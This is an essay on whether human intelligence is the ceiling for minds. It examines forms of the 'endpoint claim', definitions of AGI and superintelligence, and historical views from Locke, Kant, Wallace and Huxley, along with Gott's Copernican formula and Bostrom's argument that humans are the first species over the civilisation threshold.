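# Are humans the final stage of intelligence? Anthropocentric assumptions in forecasts of its future

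## What it means to say that intelligence ends with humans

Many forecasts about the future of intelligence treat human ability as the point where growth stops. The endpoint claim is that human intelligence is the highest kind possible, or close to the best achievable in practice. Artificial intelligence (AI), the field that builds machines to do work that people do by thinking, has made this claim a practical matter. If the claim is true, machines should level off near the ability of the best people. Otherwise, the human level is one point on a longer scale, and machines may pass it without anything special happening there.

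Researchers disagree about how far AI will exceed human ability. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report written mostly at Google DeepMind, judge it unlikely that AI would level off around the human level, at least if one counts what groups of AI systems can do together. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that relatively few real-world cognitive tasks are like chess, where human limitations let AI far outperform people. In many other areas, such as forecasting political events and persuading people to act against their own interest, they think people already come close to the best possible result because chance decides the rest.

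These positions conflict less directly than they seem to. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI capabilities to keep rising. They compare AI with trained people who often work in teams and may use simple software, while Genewein and colleagues consider AI systems that may run as millions of copies at once. So the dispute is partly about facts and partly about whether to compare AI with one person or a team, with or without tools, and on one task or all of them. The endpoint claim also has at least four versions, and it matters which one is in dispute.

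### Four forms of the endpoint claim

The boldest version, the impossibility form, holds that no higher kind of mind is possible. Its defenders can accept that another mind might be faster or remember more, but they deny that it could understand anything that people never could. Similarly, a professional scribe copies books faster than most people, but anyone who knows the alphabet can copy any book written in it.

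Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and the entrepreneur Elon Musk have defended something close to this. According to Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), both hold that the human brain can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. That falls short of the impossibility form, because a brain that could learn everything in principle might still learn slowly and poorly compared with some other mind. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have finite memory, time and attention, and so can handle only a small fraction of possible problems.

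Their reply shifts the argument from what is possible in principle to what is achievable in practice. The practical form of the endpoint claim is that better minds may be conceivable, but humans are already near the best achievable. In noughts and crosses, for example, a ten-year-old who has learned the game properly never loses, and even the cleverest opponent could only draw with her. She has reached the ceiling, the best performance any mind could achieve on a given task. Elsewhere the ceiling is low because of irreducible uncertainty, the part of an outcome that no available information or skill could predict. Intelligence doesn't help anyone predict the toss of a fair coin. Sport falls between these two cases. Leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep teams even, as Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026) points out, and the more even the teams, the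 less an expert's knowledge helps. A defender of the practical form has to show that most important tasks resemble these cases, which is harder than finding examples.

A halt in AI progress is also different from a limit on intelligence. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper about AI systems that improve themselves, separates the limits of intelligence itself, which bind even an optimal reasoner, from limits reached earlier because of the particular AI system that began the process. If limits of the second kind halted AI progress near the human level, forecasters who expected a halt would have been right, but much better minds might still be possible.

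The no-meaning form is an objection to the question. On this view, "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning, so there is no scale on which anything could stand above people. Similarly, nobody can say whether a weightlifter or a marathon runner is the better athlete until somebody picks an event. Narayanan and Kapoor also use this argument. They consider intelligence ill-defined as a comparison between species, let alone measurable on one dimension, and they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with AI's help. If there is no such scale, humans are not at the top of it, and the forecast that machines will rise above them has no clear meaning either.

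Some comparisons of intelligence don't depend on how tasks are weighted. An athlete who beat a weightlifter at lifting and a runner at running would be better than both, however one weighted the two events. Likewise, a system that outdid people at every task they care about would rank above them on any weighting. Genewein and colleagues instead fix the weights by adopting a formal measure, the Legg–Hutter score, which is an agent's average performance over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more. Those weights are debatable, but they give "more intelligent" a definite meaning.

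In the remaining, unargued form, a forecaster stops at human level and gives no reason. Reading that stopping point as a limit on intelligence is a mistake, but an easy one to make because human level sounds like a final stage. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about "human-machine intelligence parity", which the site defines by performance on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. An answer gives a date for parity but no information about what happens afterward. Asking only about parity can still be reasonable, since it is a natural milestone.

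These four forms call for different evidence. A task on which machines far outdo the best people counts against the practical form, at least for that task. It may not count against the impossibility form, whose defenders already allowed for differences of speed and memory. No test result alone can settle whether "smarter" has a meaning. A forecaster who has given no reason for stopping at humans has offered nothing to refute, so the only sensible response is to ask for the reason.

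### Highest, last and best

The phrase "final stage" combines the idea that there are no higher minds than human ones with the idea that no other minds will come later. Either could be true without the other. In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a law that would permanently prohibit superintelligent AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). If every country passed such a law and it held permanently, humans might remain the most intelligent beings on Earth even if higher intelligence were possible. The ban has a purpose only if such intelligence may be possible. Conversely, machines that equalled human intelligence but never exceeded it would come later without being higher minds.

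Whether higher minds would be welcome is a separate question from whether they are possible or likely. People can hope for or dread superintelligence whether or not they expect it. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at the AI company OpenAI, backed the bill with a statement that superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong". "Higher" here means more able, not kinder or more valuable, although some philosophers have linked ability and goodness. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a tradition going back to Immanuel Kant in which greater rationality brings a better understanding of morality and a greater power to act on it. People who argue that superintelligence is dangerous have to reject that link, but the disagreement does not affect which minds are possible or likely.

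### Three routes past present humans

Machines are the route that most forecasts have in view, but there are two others.

One way intelligence could exceed its present human level is by altering humans. Chatham House's *Combining AI's Power with Self-centered Human Nature Could Be Dangerous* (2019) lists an augmented brain, a cyborg (a person who is part machine) and an upload (a mind transferred from a brain to a computer). A person with an altered brain who far outthought everyone alive might still count as human, but would disprove the endpoint claim, which says that present human ability is the limit.

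The other is to organise. A research field solves problems that none of its members could solve alone, without any member becoming cleverer. Genewein and colleagues count large collectives of AI agents among the possible pathways to superintelligence. They are most confident about collectives, so a single AI system that levelled off near the ability of a single person would not prove them wrong.

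People also work in groups, so whether AI has surpassed "humans" can depend on whether it is compared with one person, a committee or an entire profession.

### Which humans, on which tasks

"Human level" means performance equal to that of a specified group of people on specified tasks. Without the group and the tasks, the phrase means little. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that "the level of a human" has no fixed reference point because people differ so much in ability, culture, schooling and access to tools. The objection is fair when no group is specified. Researchers can address it by choosing a group, though they do not all choose the same one.

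The choice shows up in definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. Genewein and colleagues set the bar at the median human on most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets it at a well-educated adult. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. Testers would give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. They would then calculate what percentage of the sample each system beats in each faculty. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half the sample, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost everybody in it. Burnell and colleagues caution that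 no practical sample is likely to include the full extent of human ability. Percentiles also can't distinguish a system slightly better than the best person tested from one a thousand times better.

The choice of human comparison group can greatly change the result. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) examined old video games that researchers once used to test AI. The customary scale put random play at 0% and a human baseline, in effect a beginner, at 100%. On that scale Rainbow, a leading program then but now long out of date, had a median score of about 200%, or twice "human level". The human world records had a median of about 4,400%. When Toromanoff and colleagues set the records at 100% instead, Rainbow's median fell to about 4%. The human range is the distance between the weakest and strongest human performers at a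 task. Where it is this wide, a program can be far above one group of people and far below another.

The term "superintelligence" needs the same careful definition. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, and *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) adopts his definition. As *AI as IA* (2025) observes, this does not specify how such an intellect would be built, so an altered human could qualify. Genewein and colleagues set a stricter test, in which a superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. They need a cut-off date because people become more capable as their tools improve. Without one, people could in theory meet any standard by first building a superintelligence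 and then giving it the problem. A system that passed this test would still not be all-knowing or all-powerful.

Politicians use "superintelligence" more loosely. A summary of the American bill by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, so AI that only equals people would count. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026) instead describes AI that "exceeds" people across most domains. The same article reports that President Donald Trump has told his administration to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", which would make the term apply to AI of any strength. In what follows, superintelligence means a system far better than humans, and on some definitions far better than large groups of experts, at nearly all cognitive tasks.

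How a machine acquires its abilities may also affect how far it can go. A language model learns to predict text, most of it written by people. Developers then usually train it further on particular tasks. One common method is reinforcement learning, in which the system tries things, receives a reward for good results, and shifts towards whatever earned the reward, without needing a human example to copy. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe models that combine text prediction with rewards for answers that a computer can check. Some arguments for a human limit on AI depend on the fact that predicting human text ties a system to human performance in a way that rewards for results do not.

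### Two errors with similar names

Critics often call the endpoint claim anthropocentric, a word easily confused with "anthropomorphic". Millière and Rathkopf compare the two. Anthropomorphism is attributing human traits to something that may lack them, as when a driver thinks a car is sulking. An anthropocentric assumption takes human abilities as the standard or limit for all minds without giving a reason. An example is denying that a dog could follow a day-old trail on the grounds that no person can smell one.

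With AI, the two errors often have opposite effects. Anthropomorphism leads people to credit a machine with understanding it may not have. Anthropocentric assumptions lead them to dismiss an ability because the machine exercises it in an unfamiliar way, or to assume that the ability cannot exceed the human level. Millière and Rathkopf suspect that researchers make the second error while trying to avoid the first. The errors can also occur together. Chatham House uses "anthropomorphic bias" for the expectation that AI will become more human-like as it develops. This expectation projects human traits onto machines and also assumes that their development leads toward the human mind.

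Comparing machines with people is not in itself a mistake. Human cognition is the best-studied example of intelligence, and Millière and Rathkopf accept that research on language models has to begin from it. They object to turning that starting point into a condition that every other mind must meet. Calling a claim anthropocentric also does not show that it is false. The child at noughts and crosses really is at the ceiling, because perfect play by both sides always ends in a draw, whoever the players are.

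## The comparison with Copernicus and Darwin

A popular reason for doubting that humans are the final stage of intelligence comes from the history of science. People once believed that they lived at the centre of the universe and that God had made them separately from the animals. Copernicus then put the Sun at the centre, and Darwin argued that humans descended from animals. Anyone who now thinks that no mind could surpass the human mind would seem to be making the same kind of mistake.

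In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that current language models already have general intelligence, at least in the sense in which individual people have it. The philosophy news site Daily Nous quotes their closing passage in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. They write that Copernicus displaced humans from the centre of the cosmos and Darwin displaced them from a privileged place in nature. The mathematician Alan Turing then suggested that humans "might not embody the only way to be intelligent". They invite readers to rethink the human position again.

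That conclusion is weaker than it may look, because a different way of being intelligent need not be a better one. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes how Chen and colleagues sort the evidence for general intelligence into three ascending tiers: ordinary conversation, expert work such as winning gold medals at academic olympiads, and revolutionary scientific discovery. They hold that the leading models have reached the lower two tiers and that general intelligence doesn't require the highest. Mikhail Belkin, a computer scientist and the second author, told Johnson that people now face the prospect of "more kinds of minds than we had previously entertained".

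Chen and colleagues use the comparison to argue that humans are not alone, whereas the endpoint claim is about whether anything could rank above them. To get from one to the other, one must argue that science keeps removing human privileges, that being the most intelligent is one of them, and that science will therefore probably remove it too. Whether this argument works depends on what people believed before Copernicus and Darwin, and on how much a few examples can prove.

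Chen and colleagues also borrow Turing's explanation of why people resist. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing answered several objections to the idea that machines could think. One, which he called "Heads in the Sand", was that thinking machines would be dreadful, so we should hope and believe that they are impossible. Turing thought that few people say this so openly but most are drawn to it, because they like to believe that humans are superior to the rest of creation. They would like that superiority to be necessary, because then they could not lose it. He expected the feeling to be strongest among intellectuals, who value thinking most and so are most inclined to base human superiority on it.

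Turing thought this objection too flimsy to need refuting and suggested consolation instead. He answered most of the other objections on their merits. He cited wishful thinking to explain why an argument he considered bad was popular, not to show that machines could think.

### Minds above humans before Darwin

The longer argument assumes, with some truth, that people used to put themselves at the top. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues, 2025) traces human-centred thinking in the West to the creation story in Genesis, in which humans are the pinnacle of creation. But it adds that the Jewish scholar Moses Maimonides rejected this reading in the twelfth century, more than three hundred years before Copernicus. Maimonides thought humans were a tiny part of a vast universe, and that it was arrogant to suppose God had arranged everything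 around them. His reasons were theological and did not depend on new astronomy.

Most educated Europeans of the time also believed in angels, which are minds above the human one. In *Of the Names of Substances*, a chapter of *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), the philosopher John Locke argued that there were probably a great many kinds of them. He wrote that the living world has no gaps below humans. Some fish fly, seals live both on land and in the water, and some animals seem to know and reason as well as some people. He thought a wise and powerful creator would probably have made the steps above humans just as gentle. He also reasoned that because humans are much further from God's infinite perfection than from the lowest thing that exists, there are probably more species above them than below.

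Locke also noticed that people can form an idea of a higher mind only by imagining more of what they find in their own, such as knowledge and power. Anyone describing superintelligence still faces this difficulty. Locke thought the higher species might differ from one another in ways for which humans have no ideas.

Copernicus's astronomy suggested where these many minds might live. If the Earth is one planet among several, the others may resemble it. In *New Conjectures Concerning the Planetary Worlds, Their Inhabitants and Productions* (1698), the Dutch astronomer Christiaan Huygens wrote that a follower of Copernicus could hardly help wondering whether the planets had inhabitants. He named several earlier writers who had said they did, including Kepler, Giordano Bruno and Nicholas of Cusa, who died before Copernicus was born.

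Immanuel Kant went further in his *Universal Natural History and Theory of the Heavens* (1755) and ranked the inhabitants of the planets. He reasoned that minds depend on bodies, and that coarse, heavy matter makes thought sluggish. Newton had calculated that Jupiter and Saturn are less dense than the Earth, so Kant concluded that bodies, and therefore minds, become finer with distance from the Sun. The length of the day seemed to him to confirm this. A day and night on Jupiter last about ten hours, barely enough time for a human to sleep, so he thought its inhabitants must get things done much faster.

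This put humans on the middle rung, above the inhabitants of Mercury and Venus and below those of Jupiter and Saturn. Kant borrowed a joke from the poet Alexander Pope and imagined higher beings who would look at Newton as people look at an ape. He thought the scale of minds had a lowest point but no upper limit. He compared people who believed the universe existed for their sake to the lice in a satire, who take the beggar's head they live on for the whole world.

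Kant thought his rule about distance from the Sun was close to a proven certainty. It was wrong, and spacecraft have since visited all these planets and found no inhabitants. He was right that people overrate their own importance, but that was not evidence about life on Saturn.

Kant's universe also shows that the centre was not always considered the best place. He put the dullest minds nearest the middle of creation, where he thought matter was densest. Dante had put Hell at the centre of the Earth. Dennis Danielson, a historian of ideas, has argued that many writers before Copernicus regarded the middle of the universe as its lowest point, where heavy and corruptible things collected. On that view, setting the Earth among the planets was closer to a promotion than a demotion. Galileo welcomed it in those terms in 1610, writing that the Earth was not the sump into which the universe's filth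 drains.

In the scheme that Locke and Kant inherited, humans had never been at the top of the scale of minds, so Copernicus did not remove them from that position.

### How humans came to the top

Humans seem to have become the highest known intelligence mainly because scientists stopped including angels in their account of nature and astronomers found no intelligent life elsewhere. This didn't require any discovery that people were more intelligent than Locke had thought. This account simplifies a long history, and many people still believe in angels. But science had stopped recognising any beings superior to humans by the time Darwin linked humans to other animals.

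Alfred Russel Wallace, who had discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, then gave humans a special place within evolution. He announced the idea in an 1869 review and set it out fully the next year in *The Limits of Natural Selection as Applied to Man*. He started from a principle he shared with Darwin, that natural selection can produce only what is useful to an animal at the time and so cannot produce an organ for later use.

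Wallace next compared skulls. On a scale where ape brains averaged 10, those of "civilised" people averaged 32 and those of the people he called savages 26. He shared much of his period's contempt for the latter, and thought their way of life demanded little more intelligence than that of a wolf pack or a fox. A brain slightly larger than a gorilla's would have been enough, he argued, yet theirs were nearly as large as a philosopher's. He concluded that natural selection could not have built a brain so far in advance of any need for it, so something else must have. He made similar arguments about bare skin, the hand and the singing voice. He inferred that a superior intelligence had guided human development for a purpose, as a farmer breeds wheat. He wrote that people could hardly avoid seeing humanity as "the ultimate aim and outcome of all organized existence".

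The review dismayed Darwin. Before reading it, he had written to Wallace on 27 March 1869 that he hoped Wallace had not "murdered too completely your own & my child", meaning their theory. On 14 April, after reading it, he praised most of the review but said he would have thought someone else had added the remarks on humans. "I differ grievously from you," he wrote, and he saw no need for any additional cause to explain humans. Early in 1870 he was still complaining about the subject, and told Wallace that he wrote like a naturalist who had metamorphosed backwards.

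The weakest step in Wallace's argument is the claim that some people's way of life required little intelligence. Hunter-gatherers have to track animals, recognise hundreds of plants, find their way home, and keep up with friendships, debts and quarrels. Wallace's own evidence should have made him doubt the claim. He described two hundred Santal prisoners in India, on parole to work for wages, who walked thirty miles back to prison when cholera struck because they had given their word. He used the story to show that their moral sense went beyond anything useful, but it also shows that they understood contracts, wages and promises, as other animals do not.

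Wallace's contemporaries found other faults in his argument. *Man and Natural Selection*, a reply of 1871, asks whether all the higher animals might have more brain power than they habitually use. Trainers find that animals can learn things they would never do in the wild. If spare capacity is common, it needs no special explanation. Wallace's use of brain size as a measure of intellect was also doubtful. SciPer's *Review of Contributions to the Theory of Natural Selection*, a summary of a hostile review of Wallace's book, reports the reviewer's objection that elephants and whales have larger brains than Napoleon had.

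The principle that Wallace began with leads somewhere else if one keeps it and drops the claim about surplus brains. He recalled Darwin's point that natural selection produces only relative perfection, and advances a creature just far enough beyond its rivals to survive. A hiker being chased by a bear along with a friend only has to outrun the friend. If human intelligence arose in this way, nothing about the process suggests that it stopped at the best intelligence possible. That leaves open how much better a mind could be, but it removes one reason for expecting humans to be at the ceiling. (The argument that humans are simply the first species clever enough to build a civilisation starts from the same thought.)

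Wallace did not hold the endpoint claim in its strongest form. He thought humans were still advancing, and his theory required at least one higher intelligence to guide their development. He later argued, in *Man's Place in the Universe* (1903), that the Sun lies near the centre of the system of stars and that the Earth is probably the only home of intelligent life. Co-discovering natural selection evidently did not stop him from putting humans back in the middle of the universe.

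The biologist Julian Huxley argued that only humans could make further evolutionary progress, but he did not appeal to a guiding intelligence. In the closing chapter of *Evolution: The Modern Synthesis* (1942), he measured progress by how far a creature controls its surroundings and can live independently of them. He thought every other line of animals had become too specialised to progress further by this standard. Insects, for example, breathe through a system of tubes that keeps them small, which leaves little room for a brain. Humans could still progress because speech and abstract thought let them build on what others had learned. He doubted that even apes would develop these abilities if humans died out.

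The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane had already warned in 1932 that talk of progress in evolution owed more to people patting themselves on the back than to clear scientific thinking. Huxley replied that human control over nature was a plain fact, whoever pointed it out. He had a point, but he argued that only humans could make further progress, not that their progress had a limit, and he expected them to go much further. His argument also concerns animals, which have to evolve from other animals. The dead ends he described result from features of their bodies, such as the breathing tubes of insects, and engineers who build a machine do not have to start from an animal's body.

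Forty years before Huxley's book, the novelist H. G. Wells had drawn a different lesson from evolution. In *The Discovery of the Future*, a lecture at the Royal Institution in London in January 1902, he argued that science could learn about the future as geologists had learned about the remote past, by reasoning from general causes. We can predict the shape of the heap when a cart tips out its sand, even though we can't predict where each grain will land. Wells thought one of the clearest things about the future was that humans were not final. A long series of creatures had led up to them, and he saw no sign that the series had stopped. He found the question of what would come after them the most fascinating of all, and the hardest to answer.

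Wells then listed ways humanity might end, including a collision in space, a plague and the cooling of the Sun. He did not believe any of them would happen, and admitted that this was mostly faith in human destiny. His argument that humans are not the final stage doesn't depend on that faith. If a process produced humans and is still running, anyone who says it has finished needs to give a reason. But natural selection could hardly change the human brain much in a few centuries, so Wells's argument gives grounds for thinking higher minds are possible and almost none for expecting them soon.

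### Gott's formula

In the 1993 Nature paper *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*, the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott turned the Copernican idea into a calculation. Copernicus taught people not to assume that they occupy a special place. Gott extended this rule to time, arguing that someone who encounters a thing with a beginning and an end should not assume that they are seeing it at a special moment in its life.

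Suppose that r is the fraction of humanity's total time that has already passed. If the present is a random moment in that time, every value of r between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and there is a 95% chance that r lies between 0.025 and 0.975. The future is then the past multiplied by (1 − r)/r. If r is 0.975, the future is one thirty-ninth as long as the past. If r is 0.025, it is 39 times as long. So, with 95% confidence:

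past ÷ 39 < future < past × 39

Gott took the human past to be 200,000 years. This gives humans between about 5,100 and 7.8 million more years.

He had tried the method informally in 1969, when he visited the Berlin Wall, then eight years old. The 50% version of the formula puts something's remaining lifetime between a third of its current age and three times that age, which gave the wall another 2⅔ to 24 years. It fell 20 years later. One success proves little, since a 50% interval should be right half the time.

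The interval for humanity concerns how long the species lasts, and a species can survive long after another has surpassed it in intelligence, as chimpanzees have. Testing the endpoint claim would require applying the formula to the period in which humans have been the most intelligent beings on Earth. Suppose that this period has also lasted 200,000 years, setting aside whether Neanderthals were as intelligent. The formula puts the chance that a period ends within the next y years at y ÷ (past + y). For the coming century this is 100 ÷ 200,100, or about 1 in 2,000. Taken literally, the numerical version of the Copernican argument makes it very unlikely that anything will surpass humans soon.

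A different starting date gives a very different answer. Electronic computers have existed for about 80 years, and humans have been ahead of them in general ability for all or most of that time. If we use this period instead, the chance that human superiority over computers ends within a century is 100 ÷ 180, or 56%. Both calculations follow the same rule, which doesn't specify which period to use.

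A similar problem affects the general principle behind such reasoning. Rodemann and colleagues discuss the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version, the self-sampling assumption, which tells people to reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers in their "reference class". The result depends on who belongs to the class. If it includes any future thinking machines, and these will vastly outnumber people, it is surprising to find oneself a human living before them. Some would take this as a sign that such machines will never be numerous. If the class contains only humans, being human is unsurprising and gives no information about machines.

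Gott's formula works best for somebody who knows nothing about a thing except its age. Applied to a day-old baby, it gives a 95% chance that the baby will live for between 37 minutes and 39 more days. Nobody should believe this, because there are good records of how long people live. In 2000 the physicist Carlton Caves made the same point by offering to bet Gott that several dogs, all more than ten years old, would each die before doubling their age. The formula gives each dog an even chance of doing so. Caves chose old dogs, which broke the formula's assumption that a thing is observed at a random moment in its life. But anyone who knows how long dogs usually live can tell that a dog is old, so the assumption doesn't hold for them either.

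People who ask about the future of intelligence also know much more than its age. In 200,000 years, only the last few generations have built machines that can do intellectual work. According to Chen and colleagues, some of these machines now perform at the level of experts. This is a strong reason to think that the present is an unusual moment in the history of intelligence. We should therefore use evidence about brains and machines, whether or not it favours human supremacy, instead of the formula, just as we use records of births and deaths for the baby.

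### How much a few examples can prove

Without the formula, the Copernican argument is an ordinary induction: science has undermined claims that humans are special before, so it will probably do so again. Whether the argument succeeds depends on which examples people choose.

The usual list is short and varies by author. The only rule is that each item should make humans look less special. In 1917 Sigmund Freud named three blows to human self-love: Copernicus's, Darwin's and his own, since he believed psychoanalysis had shown that people are not masters of their own minds. The philosopher Luciano Floridi later added Turing as a fourth. Chen and colleagues leave Freud out.

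The list of discoveries that made humans seem less special, such as those of Copernicus and Darwin, leaves out cases that point the other way. Locke expected there to be more species of intelligent beings above humans than species below them, and science has found none above. Kant's superior Saturnians do not exist. Astronomers have listened for signals from other civilisations since 1960 and have not confirmed one. In each case people had assumed that higher or equal minds existed elsewhere, and the evidence so far makes humans look more unusual than before.

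Laplace's rule for estimating the chance that a pattern will continue shows how much the choice of cases matters. The rule adds one to the number of successes and divides by the number of trials plus two. Copernicus and Darwin make two successes in two trials, which gives a chance of three in four that the next human privilege will fall too. Counting Locke's angels and Kant's Saturnians as failures lowers the chance to one in two. Neither figure should persuade anybody, because the rule assumes that the cases are all of the same kind and that nobody has hand-picked them. Turing warned against this sort of reasoning, though he was writing about people who judged all machines by the few they had seen. He gave the example of an English child who has met only English speakers and so may conclude that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

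The cases also differ in kind. Copernicus changed beliefs about where humans live, and Darwin changed beliefs about where they came from, but neither showed that anyone was more intelligent than humans. Humans can accept both findings and still be the most intelligent beings unless something surpasses them.

Darwin does help the opponent of the endpoint claim in a different way. If a creator had made humans as the finished image of something perfect, that would be a reason to expect no higher mind among created things. Someone who accepts Darwin's account loses that reason, and natural selection doesn't supply another because it doesn't aim at a final product. This doesn't show that higher minds are possible, but it means that a defender of the endpoint claim needs another argument.

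Modesty about humans can also be a reason not to expect minds like theirs elsewhere. *Paleontological Tests*, a paper from the late 2000s by the astrophysicist Charles Lineweaver, makes this case about the search for intelligent life beyond Earth. Many people involved in that search expect evolution to lead towards human-like intelligence wherever life begins. They suppose that if humans had not developed it first, some other species would have. Lineweaver called this the Planet of the Apes hypothesis and thought it was itself anthropocentric, because it treats a peculiarity of one species as the direction in which all life evolves.

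Lineweaver compared human intelligence with an elephant's trunk. People who chart brain size along the line of ancestors that led to them find an impressive rise. Elephants who charted nose length along their own line would find an equally impressive rise, and might conclude that evolution tends towards trunks. To test whether evolution tends towards human-like intelligence, Lineweaver looked at places where animals evolved in isolation for tens of millions of years, such as Australia, South America, Madagascar and New Zealand. None of them produced a native species that could build a radio telescope, his working standard for human-like intelligence.

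Humans did not meet that demanding standard until the 1930s. Crows, dolphins and octopuses solve difficult problems with brains that evolved along very different lines, which suggests that some forms of intelligence have evolved several times. But Lineweaver's argument does count against the idea that every kind of life is climbing the same ladder, with humans on the highest rung so far. Huxley also thought that human intelligence was unlikely to evolve again, but he took this as a sign of how far humans had progressed, while Lineweaver takes it as a sign that humans are one odd species among many.

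Even if he is right, higher minds may still be possible. His evidence concerns how often evolution produces a certain kind of intelligence without anyone trying to, whereas AI developers are trying to produce it. Design can produce things that evolution has not. For example, engineers have made wheels for thousands of years, although no animal rolls on them.

### What an accusation of bias can show

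Turing may well be right that many people believe in human supremacy because they want it to be true, but that doesn't show that they are wrong. A father might say that his daughter is the fastest swimmer in her school. If he would say so however fast she swam, his claim is no evidence either way, and someone who wants to know should look at her times instead.

The same reasoning applies to the endpoint claim. If people would believe in human supremacy whether or not it were true, its popularity should not count in its favour, and its probability depends on the other evidence. An accusation of bias can therefore be a reason to disregard someone's testimony, but not their argument, which doesn't depend on their motives.

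Wallace, for example, told Darwin in his reply of 18 April 1869 that his opinions on humans had changed "solely" because of remarkable phenomena, which he believed he had tested and which science did not yet recognise. He meant spiritualism, so by his own account his argument about brains had not changed his mind. But the argument was still in print, and it might have been sound even if he had come to his view through séances, so his critics had to show what was wrong with it, which they did by discussing brains.

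A charge of bias can also be mistaken. Chen and colleagues point out that people judge one another's intelligence from behaviour, without looking inside anyone's head, and argue that machines should be judged the same way. On Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin replied that considering where the behaviour came from isn't bias. A big enough table listing an answer to every possible question could, in principle, supply the replies in any typed conversation, but nobody would call it intelligent. A shopper can usually recognise fruit at a glance, but if she learns that somebody has been filling the shops with imitation fruit, she should look more closely. Maudlin thinks that knowing how engineers built a computer is relevant in the same way.

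Maudlin's point concerns whether a machine really is intelligent, while the practical form of the endpoint claim concerns what a mind can achieve. If a machine cures a disease, the cure is real whatever we call the process. But his point has some force there too, because knowing how a system produces its answers helps to predict how it will do on untried questions. A table of answers, for example, would fail on any question missing from it.

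Other readers of the post objected to the charge of anthropocentrism that Chen and colleagues make against critics who say that general intelligence requires a body. Will Conner answered that nobody serious requires a human body, and that many of these critics readily call some molluscs intelligent. Daniel Story noted that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. If some of those tasks involve moving about in the world, he argued, it is odd to call somebody biased for including them. These critics also give a reason for requiring a body, which is that an intelligent being has to respond to feedback from its surroundings. That reason may be poor, but the charge of anthropocentrism doesn't show that it is.

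People who build AI have the opposite bias. A company that might create a superior mind can raise more money and recruit better staff than one whose product will level off at the ability of a competent clerk. Its engineers may also enjoy thinking they are making the most important invention in history. People who warn that the invention could be a disaster have a similar temptation, since a superior mind would make their work important too. But commercial interest doesn't always inflate claims about AI. Johnson reports a complaint by Chen and colleagues that industry leaders judge AI by what would be profitable. These leaders ask for perfect reliability or revolutionary discoveries, which nobody demands of a person before calling them intelligent.

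The comparison with Copernicus can also flatter the person making it, since announcing the next great blow to human pride puts them beside Copernicus and Darwin. Freud did this openly. Elisa Freschi, another reader who commented on the post, called the Nature article self-aggrandising and gave its conclusion as her example. She may be right about the tone, but the tone doesn't affect whether machines can surpass people.

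## Whether human success came from the brain or from civilisation

Darwin pointed out that natural selection advances a species only a little beyond its rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom reasoned similarly about humans in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, writing that people are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". He argued that they filled that niche because they got there first, not because they were ideally suited to it. If he is right, human ability is roughly the least that a civilisation requires, and it would be surprising if it were also the most that any mind could have.

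### The first species over the threshold

The argument's premise is that starting a technological civilisation takes some minimum level of intelligence. Our ancestors began below this minimum and rose towards it slowly, as genes for more capable brains spread over hundreds of thousands of years. Once a species reaches the minimum, its culture starts to develop, and culture changes much faster than genes. A useful idea can cross a continent within a few lifetimes, while a useful gene takes hundreds of generations to spread. The first species to reach the minimum therefore builds cities and laboratories before evolution can make it much more intelligent, so its members are still near the minimum when they ask how intelligent they are.

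Vertebrates moved onto land in a similar way. The first to leave the water, between 350 and 400 million years ago, were close relatives of fish and must have been clumsy walkers. Their clumsiness hardly mattered, because they had no other vertebrates to compete with on land. They were not the best land animals possible, since better ones, such as cheetahs and eagles, evolved later.

The dates roughly fit the argument. The human line separated from that of chimpanzees about 7 million years ago, and the oldest known fossils of *Homo sapiens* are about 300,000 years old. Farming began about 12,000 years ago and industry about 250 years ago. By Bostrom's figures, humanity in early prehistory needed about a million years to raise output enough to support another million people at subsistence level. By 5000 BC, after farming had begun, this took two centuries, and the modern economy grows by that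 much every ninety minutes. Evolution had little time to improve the brain while growth was speeding up.

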